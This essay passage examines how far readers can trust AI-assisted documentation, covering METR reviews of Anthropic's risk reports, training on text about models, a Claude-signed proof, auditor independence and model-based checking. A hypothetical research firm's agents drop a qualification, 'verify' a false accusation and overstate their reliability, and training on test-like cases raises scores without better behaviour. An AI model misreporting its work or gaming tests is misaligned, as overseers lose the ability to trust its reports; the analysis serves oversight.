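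The public statement may have been literally true, but it placed Anthropic on the reassuring side of 2 without telling readers how tiny the difference between 1.97 and 2 was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nothing suggests that Claude wrote the understated sentence, and a person can choose such wording just as easily.

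METR could find the problem only because it saw material that the public had not, which also limits what its readers can verify. For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR was uncertain how to interpret much of the material.

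Other reviews left readers with less to take on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Opus 4.6, METR saw an unredacted version of the report and found the evidence generally clear. Such reviews can also lead to changes in the document under review. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, and the second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

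### When text about a model becomes training data

Text about one model may help shape the next. Anthropic trains Claude partly on public web pages, and Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026. The data could include the system cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, both published in April, and thousands of comments on them, unless the company filtered these out.

Experiments show that training on such text can affect how a model behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This improved the models' behaviour in situations quite unlike those documents, and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases that resembled a test raised the score on that test but did not improve behaviour in separate audits. The researchers deliberately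 chose and trained on these documents, so one system card among billions of web pages would presumably have a much smaller effect.

A possible example comes from mathematics. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis, but was sceptical of its finding until people encouraged it. Anthropic (2026) suggested that the model might have learned about the limitations of AI models from its training data. If so, text about what earlier systems could not do led a later one to underestimate its abilities.

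This feedback makes self-description harder to use as evidence. Suppose the research firm publishes a page stating that its agents always flag uncertain identifications, and a later model trains on that page. If somebody asks the firm's new agents about their habits, they may repeat the claim. Their answer would seem to confirm the page, even though both statements came from the same source. Training on the page might also have made the agents more careful, and so made the claim truer. To find out, the firm would have to count how often its agents flag uncertain identifications.

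### A proof signed by Claude

Readers can check some texts without trusting the author. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page mathematics paper signed by Claude, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude constructed a counterexample, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A mathematician who distrusts both Anthropic and Claude can rerun the proof checkers, and needs to confirm only that the formal statement matches the original problem.

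A proof checker can establish that the counterexample works, but not that Claude found it, as the signature implies, or how much help it had. Anthropic's August result shows how to support a claim of authorship. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude had raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians validated the work. Alongside the paper and its formal version, Anthropic published detailed transcripts and Claude's explanation of how it had arrived at the result. The explanation is a self-report, but readers can compare it with the transcripts.

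Claims about a model's general conduct cannot be checked in a comparable way. "This model does not deceive its users" covers an unlimited number of conversations, and testers can only sample them. If an audit found no deception in 4,100 independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.07%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it was below 0.01% would take about 30,000 such sessions. Anthropic's audit used roughly 2,100 scenarios twice each, so its sessions were not fully independent. Real users will also behave in ways that no scenario anticipated. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations.

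### How auditors have to keep their distance

Financial auditing has long dealt with reports that organisations write about themselves. A company prepares its own accounts, its directors answer for them, and an auditor gives a separate opinion. To judge an auditor's independence, the US Securities and Exchange Commission considers whether the auditor has interests that align or conflict with the client's, audits its own work, acts as the client's management or employee, or acts as its advocate. Since 2002, American law has barred audit firms from keeping the books of the public companies they audit, and the lead partner must hand over after five years. The European Union generally requires public companies to change their audit firm after ten years.

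Mythos 5 would fail most of these tests as a reviewer of Claude's system cards. Anthropic trained it, gave it instructions and can replace it. It also comes close to auditing its own work, because related Claude models produced much of the evidence in the cards. Anthropic describes the reviews only as "an experimental source of additional assurance", which seems fair.

METR is much closer to an auditor, because it did not build the models or write the reports. But it had access because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could redact non-public information. An auditor's access does not depend on the client's goodwill. British company law, for example, gives auditors a right to see the books at all times, and a company cannot remove passages from the audit report that it would prefer not to publish. METR's right to disclose that redactions were made partly limits Anthropic's control, but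 a company that disliked a review could still refuse the next one.

Auditors also have settled accounting standards to apply, but no comparable standard defines when a risk report understates acceleration, so METR had to argue for its figure of "roughly two". METR's independence protects that judgment from Anthropic's interests but does not guarantee that it is right.

### Three partial remedies

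*Passage-level records* show who drafted, changed and approved each passage. Such a record would reveal who wrote the sentence about revisions in the Opus 5 card, and it might have exposed the misattributed quotation in the Mythos Preview card. The editing software has to create these records automatically, for the same reason that it has to record approvals. The records would show who wrote a passage, but not whether it is accurate. They would also reveal little about whose judgment it expresses, because a person who accepts 200 suggested sentences in ten minutes leaves much the same record as one who has thought about each sentence.

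*Outside reviewers with access to the evidence* can find misleading selection and wording that a reader of the finished text cannot. They also have their own reputations to lose. But a review covers only the evidence the company shares and the questions the reviewers ask, and it may come late. METR's criticism appeared about three months after the August report, when many readers had probably formed their opinion. A developer could agree to publish the review alongside the report. Anthropic (2025) did this in its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which included an internal review and one by METR.

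*A check by a different model* is inexpensive and can cover far more material than people have time to read. Mythos 5 searched internal discussions and found omissions that Anthropic thought worth correcting. But when the model finds nothing, that is weak evidence that nothing is wrong until somebody has measured how often it notices known problems. A developer could measure this by planting errors in a draft, such as deleting an incident or softening a number, as the research firm could do with its human reviewers. Using a model from another company would reduce the risks of favouritism and shared training, but different models still tend to make similar mistakes. Developers may also hesitate to give a competitor's model access to their internal messages.

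I would put outside reviewers first for claims that a developer has a strong interest in making, such as that a safety threshold has not been crossed. Model checks are most useful before that review, because they can point reviewers to passages worth examining. Passage-level records matter most after a statement turns out to be false and someone needs to find out how it got into the text.

### A reply that Corvane's lawyers could check

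Each claim in the research firm's draft letter is wrong or unsupported. The search agents did not find the judgment "independently" in any useful sense, because they ran on the same model and made the same mistake. The checking agent did not "verify" the accusation. The agents cannot know from one session that such mistakes are "rare".

The firm could let the agents write a better letter from the logs. The letter would state that both search agents had called the connection probable, that the drafting agent had removed this qualification, that the checking agent had seen only the notes, and that the director had skimmed the report before signing it. The firm would attach the instructions and notes so that Corvane's lawyers could check each sentence without trusting the agents or the firm. To claim that the mistake was rare, the firm would need an outsider to count false accusations in a large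 sample of its reports.
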